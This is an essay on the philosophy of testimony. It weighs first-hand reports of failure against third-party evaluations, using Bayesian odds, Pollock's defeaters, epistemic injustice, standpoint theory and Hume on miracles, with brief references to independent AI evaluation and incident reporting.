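# How much weight first-hand reports of failure deserve against third-party evaluation

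## What is being weighed against what

A first-hand report of failure is a person's account of a failure they experienced, such as a drug that did nothing or brakes that gave way. A third-party evaluation is someone else's judgment of the same matter, which may be a test, a trial, an audit or an expert opinion. The two often disagree, and how much weight each then deserves is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds for belief. Doctors, engineers, courts and regulators face versions of it in their daily work.

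A driver brings her car to a garage on Thursday and says the brakes failed on Tuesday. The pedal went soft as she was coming down a long hill, and the car rolled through a junction before it stopped. The mechanic checks the fluid, takes off the wheels, measures the pads and drives round the block. Everything works, so he writes "no fault found" on the invoice.

Her statement is a first-hand report. If her brother had told the story for her, the mechanic would have had only a report of a report. The inspection is an outside assessment, and because it looked for a failure and found none, its outcome is a clean result. If the manufacturer's engineers had examined the car, that would have been a developer evaluation, which is an outside assessment by the company that made the product and has an interest in the result. An independent evaluation comes from neither the maker nor the reporter. A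 neighbourhood garage is less clearly independent if it fitted the car's brake pads last month.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, says that a company knows its own system from the inside but has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no such conflict but often lack the access they need. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI developers' own industry body, accepts that outsiders can add independence of method and extra expertise, "where appropriate". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators must be free from undue influence by both the developer and whoever supplies the testing equipment, and must be able to repeat their tests and keep the work going. It examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found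 that evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent.

### Third to whom?

AI policy usually calls independent evaluation "third-party evaluation", which is confusing because philosophers use "third party" differently. In the epistemology of testimony (the study of beliefs that people get from being told things), a third party is anyone other than the speaker and the hearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses the term this way in its example of a man who says he has a new puppy, where a friend who can go and see the puppy does not need a third party's word for it. When the driver tells her story to her sister, the mechanic and the manufacturer are both third parties in this sense.

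Engineering standards don't count the manufacturer as a third party. Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, requires the assessor to be independent both of whoever provides the object and "of user interests in that object", which also rules out an expert who examines a car on the driver's behalf. AI policy also excludes the maker. Readers who are told that a third party has confirmed a product's soundness therefore need to know whether the writer meant someone other than the person complaining, or someone who is neither maker nor user.

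### Four claims in one complaint

"My brakes failed" sounds like one statement. A person who says it usually means more than one thing, and may mean all of these:

- **Experience:** the pedal felt soft and the car did not seem to slow.
- **Event:** on Tuesday, on the hill, the brakes lost their force.
- **Cause:** a worn seal let the fluid escape.
- **Frequency:** this model does it all the time.

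The driver is by far the best source for the experience claim. The mechanic may doubt her honesty or her memory, but he has no instrument that measures how a pedal felt two days ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument from Elizabeth Fricker, who objects to treating testimony as one uniform source because people speak very reliably about which music they like and much less reliably about politics. Reliability also varies among the claims within a single complaint.

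Getting from the experience to the event takes an inference. The American philosopher Pollock gives a simple example in *Defeasible Reasoning*. If a wall looks grey, it is reasonable to conclude that it is grey, but anyone who learns that the light is dim has to withdraw that conclusion, because the wall may be white. Such reasoning is defeasible, which means that it justifies its conclusion until further information undermines it. The driver reasons the same way from a soft pedal to failing brakes, and she could be wrong, for instance if her foot was half on the accelerator. But she was there at the time, and a failure that came and went may have left nothing for the mechanic to find afterwards.

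Being there helps the driver much less when the dispute is about the cause, because she could not see the seal. The mechanic can take the system apart, and he knows that air in the lines or overheated fluid would produce the same soft pedal. On frequency, the driver has evidence from only one car, and so does the mechanic if he has only inspected hers. The advantage here belongs to those who hold records on thousands of cars, such as the manufacturer, an insurer or a regulator. The assessor's advantage grows from claim to claim, but by the last claim the assessor who has it may be someone other than the mechanic, and finding no fault in one car does not give him that advantage.

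First-hand reports are sometimes better evidence than third-party tests of how often something fails. A driver who has come down the same hill four hundred times has a better idea of how often her own car malfunctions there than she could get from a bench test, but she doesn't know how often other people's cars do.

### One failure and how many

If the manufacturer replies that these brakes never fail, one authenticated failure is enough to refute that. The same reasoning applies in Pollock's standard illustration, the black swan. Observers who have seen only white swans may reasonably conclude that all swans are white, but the existence of a single black swan in Australia entails that the generalisation is false.

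It matters a great deal whether a report has been authenticated. Pollock contrasts seeing a black swan with hearing from Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. Herbert's statement is a good reason to give up the generalisation, but it does not entail that the generalisation is false, because people do not always tell the truth. The driver's complaint is like Herbert's statement until something confirms it, such as a dashboard camera or a data recorder.

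Confirmed reports of brake failure, however many there are, can't show by themselves how often the brakes fail. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of cars, and reports give only a minimum for the number of failures, since some drivers whose brakes failed will have told nobody. Forty confirmed failures would mean that at least one car in ten had failed if there were 400 cars, but at least one in 100,000 if there were four million. Finding the rate requires counting the cars and estimating how many failures went unreported.

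This asymmetry resolves many apparent conflicts. Suppose the manufacturer has good evidence that the brakes fail on one journey in 100,000, and owners of the model make a million journeys a week. Then about ten drivers a week can truthfully say their brakes failed, while the manufacturer can truthfully say the brakes are very reliable. It would be a mistake for a driver to conclude from her own case that the model is dangerous, or for the manufacturer to conclude from the rate that she imagined the failure.

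Other conflicts are only apparent, because the test and the complaint concern different conditions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from an international network of government AI institutes, instructs them to define beforehand what they are measuring, because that definition limits the claims the results can support. It also addresses external validity, meaning whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones. The mechanic tested the brakes on a short drive round the block, but the driver was complaining about a long descent, on which brakes get hot.

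An event also differs from a standing condition. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system for AI failures and want users as well as outside researchers to send in reports. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, defines an incident as a real-world event that resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that makes such a breach possible. The driver reported something like an incident, and the mechanic searched for something like a flaw. Both are right if overheated fluid caused the trouble on Tuesday and had cooled by Thursday.

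A user and an evaluator who disagree about an AI system may be describing different systems that share a name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they offer a model in many versions and through many products, and need to know which one a complaint concerns. Yet most of the twelve reporting systems in the survey collect little more than the model's name in any standard form. Brundage and colleagues add that AI systems change so often that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

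Some disputes remain after this sorting. If the car's recorder shows full brake pressure at the moment the driver says the brakes lost force, she and the engineer who reads the data disagree about the same event, so at least one of them is wrong.

### Who has to decide

The driver and her sister, who is thinking of buying the car, may both need to decide what happened on Tuesday, but they have different evidence. The driver remembers the pedal sinking, while her sister has only the driver's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* distinguishes the testifier from the recipient, and beliefs that come from perception from beliefs that come from being told. It quotes the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who says that people rely on the speaker's authority when they believe testimony, but on no such authority when they believe their own senses.

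So there is more that can go wrong for the sister. She has to get from "she says the pedal sank" to "it seemed to her that the pedal sank", which takes an honest speaker with a fair memory. Only then does she face the step from seeming to fact, which is where the driver begins. (Philosophers have disagreed since David Hume and Reid about how much credit a hearer should give a speaker at the outset.)

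The clean result is harder to weigh because neither woman watched the mechanic work. The driver has to weigh her own memory against his word, her sister has to weigh the driver's word against his, and the mechanic has to weigh his own inspection against the driver's word. All three may reason well and still end up with different degrees of confidence, so the sister can doubt the story without thinking that the driver is foolish to believe it.

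### Putting the evidence together

Odds are a convenient way to express such degrees of confidence. A probability of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The prior is how probable the failure was before the evidence in question came in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the failure is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With $F$ for the failure and $E$ for the evidence:

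$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that one car in a hundred of this age has any brake fault. Half of the drivers with a fault would come in and complain, and so would 2.5% of the drivers whose brakes are sound (the background complaint rate). A complaint is then 20 times as probable if there is a fault, so it raises the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. Now the mechanic finds nothing. If a faulty car passes his inspection one fifth as often as a sound one, the odds drop to 4:99, or about 4%. A fault is now unlikely, but still nearly four times as likely as before the driver complained.

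The second multiplication assumes that, among faulty cars, those whose drivers complain are no harder to diagnose than the rest. A fault that shows only when the brakes are hot could easily violate this assumption.

Some information changes what a piece of evidence is worth without supporting either answer. Pollock calls anything that can force a person to retract a defeasible conclusion a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false, as a black swan is for the conclusion that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion; McGrath describes it as attacking the connection between a proposition and its ground. In Pollock's example, Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's word no longer counts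 for much, but Simon has given no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent man can be right by accident. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* gives another example, an object that looks red under red lights. The lights make its looking red worthless as evidence that it is red, but they are no evidence that it is some other colour.

In the garage, recorder data showing full brake pressure would rebut the driver's claim about Tuesday. Learning that she had just switched from a car with much sharper brakes would instead undercut her claim, because sound brakes would have felt soft to her. In odds form, a rebutter is new evidence with a likelihood ratio below one, so it can push the odds lower than they were before she spoke. An undercutter moves the likelihood ratio of her complaint back towards one, so at most it returns the odds to the prior.

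People often confuse a reason to discount a report with evidence that the report is false. If someone who reports a brake failure was tired and upset, that may be a reason to set her report aside, but it isn't evidence that the brakes were sound. Similarly, a manufacturer's interest in a clean result can make its own evaluation worth less, but it doesn't show that the brakes are bad.

Pollock also points out that rebutting is mutual, while undercutting is not. If the driver and the mechanic make opposite claims about the same event, each claim is a reason to doubt the other. If the mechanic's pressure gauge turns out to be broken, his result no longer supports his claim, and it gives no reason to doubt that the gauge is broken. The driver's report then recovers whatever weight it had before the inspection.

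When two equally reliable people contradict each other and there is no other evidence, Pollock advises withholding belief. In his example, Jones comes into a windowless room and says that it is raining, then Smith comes in and says that it is not. Reasoning with odds gives a slightly different answer. If Jones's report multiplies the odds of rain by ten and Smith's divides them by ten, the two cancel and leave the prior odds unchanged. In a desert town, those odds are strongly against rain.

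## How much credit a speaker starts with

In Pollock's example of the rain, the hearer already knows that Jones and Smith are equally reliable. People who receive complaints seldom know that much about who is complaining. Suppose the driver's sister is looking at a car of the same model at a dealership, and a stranger who owns one tells her that his brakes failed last winter. To update her odds she needs a likelihood ratio for his report, but she doesn't know how often he says such things when his brakes are fine. Philosophers of testimony mostly write about justified belief rather than odds, but their oldest dispute is about whether someone in her position may give a speaker's word any credit before she has evidence about him.

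### Reasons before trust

Reductionists say that she may not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their view, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, those reasons do not ultimately rest on other people's word, and she has no undefeated reason to doubt it. Testimony then has no authority of its own, because whatever support it gives reduces to what the hearer has perceived, remembered and inferred. The view goes back to David Hume, who traced all confidence in witnesses to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (and who turned the same principle against reports of miracles). Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sister's reasoning would have to run like this:

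1. This man is telling me that his brakes failed.
2. He, or people like him, have generally been reliable about things like this.
3. So he is probably reliable now.
4. So his brakes failed.

Reductionists demand positive reasons for trusting a speaker mainly because they fear gullibility. Without that requirement, a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger she knew nothing bad about, which reductionists find plainly irresponsible. Paul Faulkner adds that speakers can lie, whereas the things people see cannot. Peter Graham replies that if free will made people too unpredictable to trust without evidence, it would also make evidence of their honesty useless, so the possibility of lying gives reductionists no advantage.

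The weak point is the second premise. To learn that people usually speak the truth, I might check Alice's word against Bill's, but then I need Carly to vouch for Bill, and eventually I reason in a circle or run out of witnesses. C. A. J. Coady noticed that Hume himself drew on other people's observations when he described the experience that supports trust in testimony. James Van Cleve answers that he has personally confirmed thousands of small reports, such as that there is beer in the fridge. In his view, what matters is how often the reports he checked proved true, even if he has checked only a small share of his beliefs.

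That answer works well for fridges but helps the sister much less, because she has almost certainly never checked a stranger's story about brakes. She has hardly any record to go on if "things like this" means reports of product failure, and the longer record of everything people tell her mixes claims about beer with claims about politics.

Elizabeth Fricker's local reductionism avoids the problem by not relying on the general record. The hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, and she has to watch for signs that he is untrustworthy. The sister may have such reasons, because the man has nothing to sell, he owned the car, and a driver is in a good position to notice that the pedal went to the floor.

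Critics reply with the example of a traveller in a foreign country who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel. She seems justified in believing the answer, yet she knows almost nothing about the passer-by or about local honesty. Tim Kenyon defends the local view by pointing out that the situation provides evidence even when the speaker is unknown. I find that persuasive for face-to-face complaints. However, some psychological research suggests that people are poor at detecting false testimony, though other researchers dispute this. If people are poor at it, monitoring may yield far less than Fricker needs, and the sister should put more weight on whether the man was in a position to know, and whether he gains by complaining, than on how sincere he looks.

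### Trust until something counts against it

Non-reductionists think that the sister may believe the man unless she has a defeater, such as news that he works for a rival dealer. Thomas Reid defended this starting point by arguing that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in childhood and grow with experience. Children trust most, and experience teaches them to trust less, so he concluded that trust must be innate, much as perception is. One objection is that this explains why children believe what they hear but doesn't show that they are justified. Van Cleve accepts that young children's trust has only a practical justification.

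Coady's own argument starts from interpretation. Imagine meeting Martians who make noises in response to the things around them:

1. Nobody could work out what the noises mean without assuming that they generally match what is there.
2. So anyone who understands a language has to assume that its speakers are generally right.
3. So testimony that people can understand at all must be generally reliable.

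Graham objects by imagining a community of honest people who understand each other perfectly but whose senses or memories fail them about anything beyond their immediate surroundings. Others could learn their language from what they say about nearby objects, but most of their other reports would be false. A man describing last winter is also talking about something beyond his immediate surroundings.

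Tyler Burge tries to derive the right to trust a speaker from the nature of assertion. He argues that an intelligible statement presented as true appears to come from a rational source, and reason is a guide to truth, so a hearer has a right to accept the statement unless she has grounds for doubt. Critics answer that a rational source can still malfunction. Burge's reasoning would apply equally in a world where most speakers were unreliable, and it is hard to believe that hearers there would have the same right.

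Reductionists raise one more objection to all three. Non-reductionists concede that a hearer must give up her belief when she has evidence that the speaker is unreliable. Laurence BonJour's work on clairvoyance suggests that they can't stop there. If a person may not rely on a clairvoyant power that she has evidence against, she may not rely on one that she has no evidence about either, and the same would go for a stranger's word. Christopher Green responds by citing fraud law. A buyer who sues a seller for lying loses if warning signs should have stopped her from believing him, but not merely because she had no independent reason to think him honest. Courts therefore already apply the position that BonJour's argument would rule out, although this shows only that the position is workable.

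### How far apart the views are in practice

Jennifer Lackey holds a mixed view. She rejects the reductionist claim that the hearer's reasons alone justify believing a speaker, but she thinks the hearer needs some reasons. Her example is a diary that an alien drops, apparently written in English and describing events on the alien's home planet. The reader has no evidence against the diary, but she also has no idea whether aliens use English words as we do, write ironically, or keep diaries to tell the truth. Lackey concludes that believing the diary would be irrational. On a mixed view like this, the hearer's reasons only have to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, but the speaker must also in fact be reliable.

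Green replies with the example of someone who wakes in a strange room and seems to see objects through a window. She has no evidence that the window isn't a screen, but most people would say she may believe what she sees. Green asks why testimony should need positive reasons if perception doesn't, even in an unfamiliar setting. Lackey's example is also too remote from ordinary life to settle much about conversations on forecourts. Any adult who hears a stranger complain about his brakes knows what brakes are, why people complain about them and roughly what someone would gain by making the complaint up.

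For that reason the theories mostly agree about real complaints. A hearer with ordinary background knowledge can meet Lackey's requirement and often Fricker's, and non-reductionists such as Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson accept that hearers must stay alert to signs of unreliability. In practice, the theories disagree about something like a one-line anonymous review, "brakes failed, avoid". A local reductionist will suspend judgment about it, whereas a non-reductionist may believe it. Graham's distinction between having some justification and having enough can narrow even that gap. The review can give the sister a little reason to think the brakes failed without giving her enough to believe it, and a little reason may be all she needs to ask the dealer for the service records.

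Default trust also matters little once someone has inspected the car. On every one of these views, a clean result is a potential defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the report, and the hearer has to weigh the report against it. Her estimate of the speaker's reliability then matters a great deal, and prejudice can distort it. A reductionist can mistake a stereotype for missing evidence of reliability, and a non-reductionist can mistake the same stereotype for a defeater.

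### When prejudice sets the credit

Miranda Fricker (not the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker) gave this damage its usual name in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007). A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer's prejudice causes him to give her less credibility than she deserves. In the central case, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity. It works through stereotypes, which distort how the hearer perceives a speaker before any deliberate reasoning. McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, notes that for Fricker the hearer is at fault both ethically and as a judge of evidence.

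The second fault is easy to underestimate. In the invented figures for the garage, a complaint multiplies the odds of a brake fault by 20. Suppose the mechanic thinks women don't understand cars, so he multiplies the odds by only 4 when the driver complains. Starting from 1:99, he gets to 4:99 instead of 20:99. His clean inspection then divides the odds by five, to 0.8:99, or about 0.8%. He now thinks a brake fault is less likely than he did before she complained, although the evidence supports about 4%, nearly four times the starting probability.

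The definition requires prejudice, but a speaker can get too little credit without it. If the driver had already brought in three sound cars with the same complaint, a mechanic who discounted her complaint about the fourth would be reasoning properly, even if this time she was right. The British Post Office disbelieved subpostmasters whose accounts its own software had got wrong, and excessive faith in a computer can cause such disbelief without any stereotype about the people complaining. Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a hearer can also wrong a speaker while giving her exactly the credit she merits. An example might be a mechanic who trusts a driver less because of her accent, when she happens to be a careless observer who merits no more trust than he gives her. Luzzi's claim is plausible as ethics, but it doesn't change how likely the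 car is to have a fault.

Fricker describes a separate injustice, now usually called hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts to make sense of what has happened to them. The standard example is sexual harassment. Before the phrase came into use in the 1970s, a woman who left a job because of it had trouble explaining why, even to herself. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) stresses the effect on the speaker, who may be unable to form a social identity of her own. Lacking the right concept also makes a person's report vague, and a hearer who takes vagueness as a sign of unreliability will discount it, even if the failure is real.

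*Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* (2014), by Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, argues that ill people are vulnerable to two kinds of epistemic injustice. Clinicians may presume that a patient is confused or emotionally unstable because she is ill, and many experiences of illness are hard to put into words that others share. Illness does sometimes impair judgment, and a delirious patient's account of the night deserves less credit than a lucid one's. But a clinician needs a sign of confusion in the particular patient to give her account less credit, and a diagnosis such as chronic pain isn't one.

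### Complaints that nobody makes

Fricker's account is about speakers who are disbelieved, while Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) is about people who fall silent. Speakers depend on hearers who are willing and able to take in what they say, and Dotson calls it epistemic violence when hearers fail to meet that need because of harmful ignorance. Sometimes hearers don't recognise the speaker as someone who could know. In other cases, which Dotson calls testimonial smothering, the speaker sees that her audience won't understand and limits her testimony to what it can accept. McWilliams's *Testimonial Withdrawal and The Ontology of Testimonial Injustice* (2024) adds that the social and political constraints on how an audience reacts can also wrong a speaker, whether or not the audience is able to hear and believe her.

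This silence distorts any count of complaints. Suppose half of all drivers with faulty brakes normally complain, but only a tenth do in a group that expects the mechanic to laugh. The garage will then record a fifth as many complaints per faulty car from that group. But each complaint doesn't necessarily deserve less weight. If drivers with sound brakes hold back to the same degree, the likelihood ratio stays at 20, and if they hold back even more, it rises.

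### Who is placed to notice

So far the aim has been to stop a hearer from giving people less credit than they have earned. Standpoint theory goes further and says that some people who usually get little credit have earned more of it than others. Feminist philosophers developed it from Marx's claim that workers are better placed than owners to see how exploitation works. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, gives the careful version, which comes down to this:

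1. People's work, their treatment by others and the concepts available to them shape what they experience and understand.
2. People at the bottom of a hierarchy meet its failures more often, and they pay more for missing them.
3. So on some questions they are likely to know things that people above them do not.

Wylie's main illustration is a novel, Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*, in which a black domestic worker solves a murder in the rich white household that employs her. The family talks in front of her as if she weren't there, and she empties its bins. She can check what she sees against what other domestic workers know, and she has become good at reading her employers because her living depends on it. The novel makes the mechanism clear, though it can't show that it happens in real life. Wylie's real-world example is archaeology, where women began to ask neglected questions about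 gender once enough of them had entered the field. Nearly half of those who attended a 1989 conference on the subject disavowed any link with feminism, so Wylie thinks their position in the profession, not just their politics, made the difference.

Wylie argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for objective knowledge. A reporter with a stake in the answer may look harder and test assumptions that a detached observer never notices, so independence is a virtue in an assessor but doesn't guarantee that he looks in the right place. Wylie also argues that fidelity to rich local evidence, such as a driver's knowledge of every sound her own car makes, competes with claims that hold across many settings, such as those a regulator can draw from records on thousands of cars.

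Wylie also sees limits to this advantage. She quotes Uma Narayan, who observes that oppressed people may know the daily workings of their oppression intimately and still not have "a clearer or better knowledge of the causes". Factory workers in Mexico's export zones know how managers squeeze more work out of them, but may lack the information to explain why their factory moved there from West Virginia. Wylie argues in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* that the difference social experience makes is contingent and specific to a problem or domain.

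The crude version of the theory drops those limits and treats being affected as a source of authority in itself. Few standpoint theorists defend it. Tilton (2024), in *Woke Excuses for Ignorance*, calls the idea that marginalised people automatically know better implausible, and points out that it doesn't explain the supposed connection between marginalisation and knowledge. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, holds that a critical standpoint exists to interpret marginalised people's beliefs in light of the distortions around them, not to accept those beliefs carelessly. But the crude version is common as practical advice, as when people say that those who haven't lived through something should simply believe those who have.

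### Deferring to whoever is in the room

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but argues against this advice. His essay opens with Helen, a journalist who offers to hand him a story because she has "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is black, but he is a professor and the son of skilled immigrants, and he never lived in the kind of poor community she had in mind. The advantages that put him on the phone with her also made him unlike the people she wanted to hear from. Deferring to whoever is present therefore tends to give influence to a group's most advantaged members, which he calls elite capture.

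The same selection affects complaints about products. A regulator that invites one patient to speak about a drug will probably get someone who is well enough to travel and confident in meetings. Her testimony about her own case may be excellent, but being invited doesn't make her a better guide to what happened to patients who were too ill to come. Táíwò also doubts that suffering teaches much by itself. He calls it "partial, short-sighted, and self-absorbed", and thinks it damages people at least as often as it enlightens them.

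*Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, by Emily Tilton and Briana Toole, discusses a more serious defence of deference, from Pearlman and Williams. In their example, a non-binary person says that whimsical pictures of mermaids or aliens on gender-neutral toilets are harmful. Pearlman and Williams hold that a listener who isn't non-binary has a prima facie duty to accept this without asking for reasons, because the speaker has expertise about the experience of belonging to the group. Preemption is a similar view about experts, in which their judgment replaces a layperson's own reasons. Tilton and Toole object that a listener who defers stops inquiring. He can't explain the judgment he has accepted, so he can't defend it to anyone else or recognise similar cases. They think he should give the testimony special weight and use it to start an inquiry.

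I think Tilton and Toole are right, and the four claims inside a complaint show why. The speaker is the best source on how the signs strike them, and it would be obtuse to demand proof of that. Whether the signs harm non-binary people in general is a question about causes and frequency, and other members of the group may disagree about it. If two of them do, a listener who must accept what affected people say has to accept contradictory claims. A listener who instead gives their reports special weight can ask what each of them has seen and whether both might be right about different places.

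Giving too much credit to either side of a dispute does harm. If the mechanic overcorrects and treats the driver's complaint as multiplying the odds of a fault by 200 instead of 20, he will put the probability of a fault at about 29% even after his clean inspection, when it is about 4%. Too much credit for the assessor harms the driver. If her sister is impressed by a manufacturer's badge and lets the clean result divide the odds by 50 instead of 5, she reaches the same answer as if she had cut the weight of the complaint from 20 to 2, although she may believe she has given the driver full credit.

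Táíwò's example of how to do better is Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began to draw its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents were reporting discoloured tap water with an alarming smell. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, said that the water was safe. It later issued a report that left out two contaminated samples and put lead levels within federal limits. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and showed that the report was false. The colour and smell were good evidence that something was wrong with the water. But dissolved lead has no colour or smell, so residents could not have detected it that way, and merely deferring to them would not have revealed it.

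### A cleaner who is right about the fumes

The theories have more trouble with an invented case. An agency cleaner who works nights in an office building tells her supervisor that the new floor detergent gives off fumes that burn her eyes and throat. He thinks agency staff complain about everything, but he sends a bottle to the supplier. The supplier's laboratory finds that the detergent gives off nothing harmful, and he closes the matter. But the fumes are real. On Thursdays a maintenance crew pours acid descaler into the floor drains, and when the cleaner empties her bucket of bleach into them a few hours later, the two react and release chlorine.

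The supervisor is wrong to count the laboratory's result against the whole complaint. The result is strong evidence against the cleaner's claim about the cause, even allowing for the supplier's interest, but it has almost no bearing on whether there were fumes, because nobody tested the air. A local reductionist can reach that verdict by asking what he has reason to trust her about. She is in the building every night and can tell when her eyes burn, but she has no way to analyse a detergent. A non-reductionist would begin by accepting both claims and then give up only the one about the detergent. Lackey's mixed view leads to the same verdict, since the cleaner is reliable about fumes and the supervisor has ordinary reasons to think so.

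Being wrong about the cause could make her less credible about the event. If she read online that the detergent was poisonous and only then began to cough, the false theory might have caused her symptoms, or at least made her notice them, and refuting it would undercut her report. If the coughing came first and she blamed the newest product in the cupboard, she made a mistake that almost anyone would make. The supervisor can find out which came first by asking her when the coughing started, and her answer may also reveal that it happens on Thursdays.

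The careful version of the standpoint argument predicts this pattern. The person exposed to a failure notices it early but explains it badly because she has never seen the maintenance schedule. A supervisor who followed the crude version would believe her that the detergent was to blame and buy another brand, and she would be breathing chlorine again the following Thursday.

1000-Word Philosophy summarises Miranda Fricker's remedy as a set of virtues that neutralise prejudice. A hearer should notice when prejudice has lowered his estimate of a speaker, and work to change that attitude. The supervisor should therefore ask how he would have treated the same complaint from a building engineer who had spent the same nights in the same corridors. The engineer would deserve more credit than the cleaner about the chemistry but no more about burning eyes, so any difference there is prejudice, and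 the supervisor should remove it. He should also be wary of the agency's complaint log. If it marks forty earlier complaints as unfounded and nobody investigated them, it is only a record of past disbelief, and he can't use it to work out how often cleaners are right, because Van Cleve's share of successful checks requires that someone has checked.

To correct for prejudice, the supervisor therefore has to give each of the cleaner's claims the credit that her evidence for it warrants. Her evidence makes the fumes probable and justifies sending someone to test the air by the drains on a Thursday night, but he can still think she is wrong about the detergent.

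## How far one report, or many, should move belief

How much the cleaner's report should move her supervisor depends on how probable harmful fumes were before she spoke, how often cleaners complain when there are fumes, and how often they complain when there are none. Suppose 5% of buildings like this one have harmful fumes at night, and 60% of cleaners complain where there are fumes and 3% where there are none. Her complaint is then 20 times as probable if the fumes are real. It raises the odds of fumes from 5:95, or 1:19, to 20:19, which raises the probability from 5% to about 51%.

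That may seem low for a complaint that only 3% of cleaners make without cause, and the supervisor might be tempted to call it 97% reliable. Counting buildings shows why he can't. Of 1,000 buildings, 50 have fumes, and 30 of their cleaners complain. In the other 950, where the air is fine, 28 or 29 cleaners complain as well, so only about half of all the complaints are right. (A clean air test would bring the figure down, by an amount that depends on how often such tests miss real fumes.)

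The rate of false complaints matters more here than the rate of true ones. If every exposed cleaner complained, instead of 60%, the probability of fumes would rise only to 64%. If false complaints came from 1% of cleaners instead of 3%, it would rise to 76%, and if they came from 6%, it would fall to 34%. When the supervisor says that agency staff complain about everything, he is claiming that the rate of false complaints is very high. At 30%, a complaint would only double the odds, and the probability would stay below 10%. But he needs evidence for such a figure, and a log of uninvestigated complaints doesn't provide it.

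### Hume on miracles and Price's reply

Philosophers have argued longest about the prior. In "Of Miracles", an essay of 1748, David Hume tried to show that testimony can hardly ever establish a miracle. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A wise person proportions belief to the evidence of experience.
2. Experience teaches how often witnesses of a given kind are right, and also how often events of the kind they describe take place.
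3. So when a witness describes something unusual, experience of such events counts against experience of such witnesses, and his word loses force.
4. A miracle breaks a law of nature, so experience counts against it without exception.
5. So testimony can't establish a miracle unless its being false would be a greater miracle still.

Hume found the same principle in a Roman saying that some stories would be incredible even from Cato. He also applied it to an Indian prince who refused to believe that water freezes, and concluded that the prince reasoned correctly. This is an awkward result for the principle because the prince was wrong.

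Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with seeing that base rates matter. Millican illustrates this with a test for a genetic condition that one person in a million has. If the test is wrong once in a thousand times, then in a population of a billion it will correctly flag 999 people and wrongly flag about a million. Almost everyone who tests positive is healthy, even though the test is 99.9% accurate.

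Richard Price thought that Hume's rule went badly wrong outside such cases. According to Stigler's *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (2018), Price wrote about half of Thomas Bayes's famous essay on probability, partly to refute Hume on miracles. He imagined a newspaper that reports uncommon events, such as a death by lightning or a birth of triplets, and gets two in three of them right. Each event is rarer than a newspaper error, so a reader who followed Hume's rule would reject all nine such stories in a week's paper, even though six were true. Lotteries are a more extreme case, because any particular result is very improbable beforehand, yet everyone rightly believes the announcement.

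Millican works through a lottery in which a slightly careless newspaper clerk takes down the winning number. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets and the clerk gets the number right 99% of the time, otherwise writing down a wrong number at random. A reader sees that a certain ticket has won. The probabilities of a true and a false report naming that ticket are:

$$\text{true: } \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.99 = 0.000099$$

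$$\text{false: } \frac{9{,}999}{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{9{,}999} = 0.000001$$

The true report is 99 times as probable as the false one, so the reader can be 99% confident. Under Hume's rule, as Millican reads it, she should disbelieve the paper, because an error (1%) is far more probable than that ticket winning (0.01%). The rule leaves out the last factor in the second line. A mistaken report could have named any of 9,999 losing tickets, so it was very unlikely to name this one.

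Now suppose that a man in a bar says, "My own ticket won," and that all winners say this, as do 1% of losers. Among 10,000 ticket holders, one winner and about 100 losers make the claim, so he is only about 1% likely to be telling the truth. His winning is exactly as improbable as the event in the newspaper, and losers speak falsely no more often than the clerk makes mistakes, but a loser who claims to have won can name only his own ticket.

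The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace drew the same contrast in 1814. Earman reprints the text in *Hume's Abject Failure* and uses it to judge the dispute. If a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that ticket 79 came up out of 1,000, the probability that it did is 90%. If the same witness announces that someone drew the only white ball from an urn with 999 black ones, the probability is under 1%, because the witness says "white" every time they misreport a black ball.

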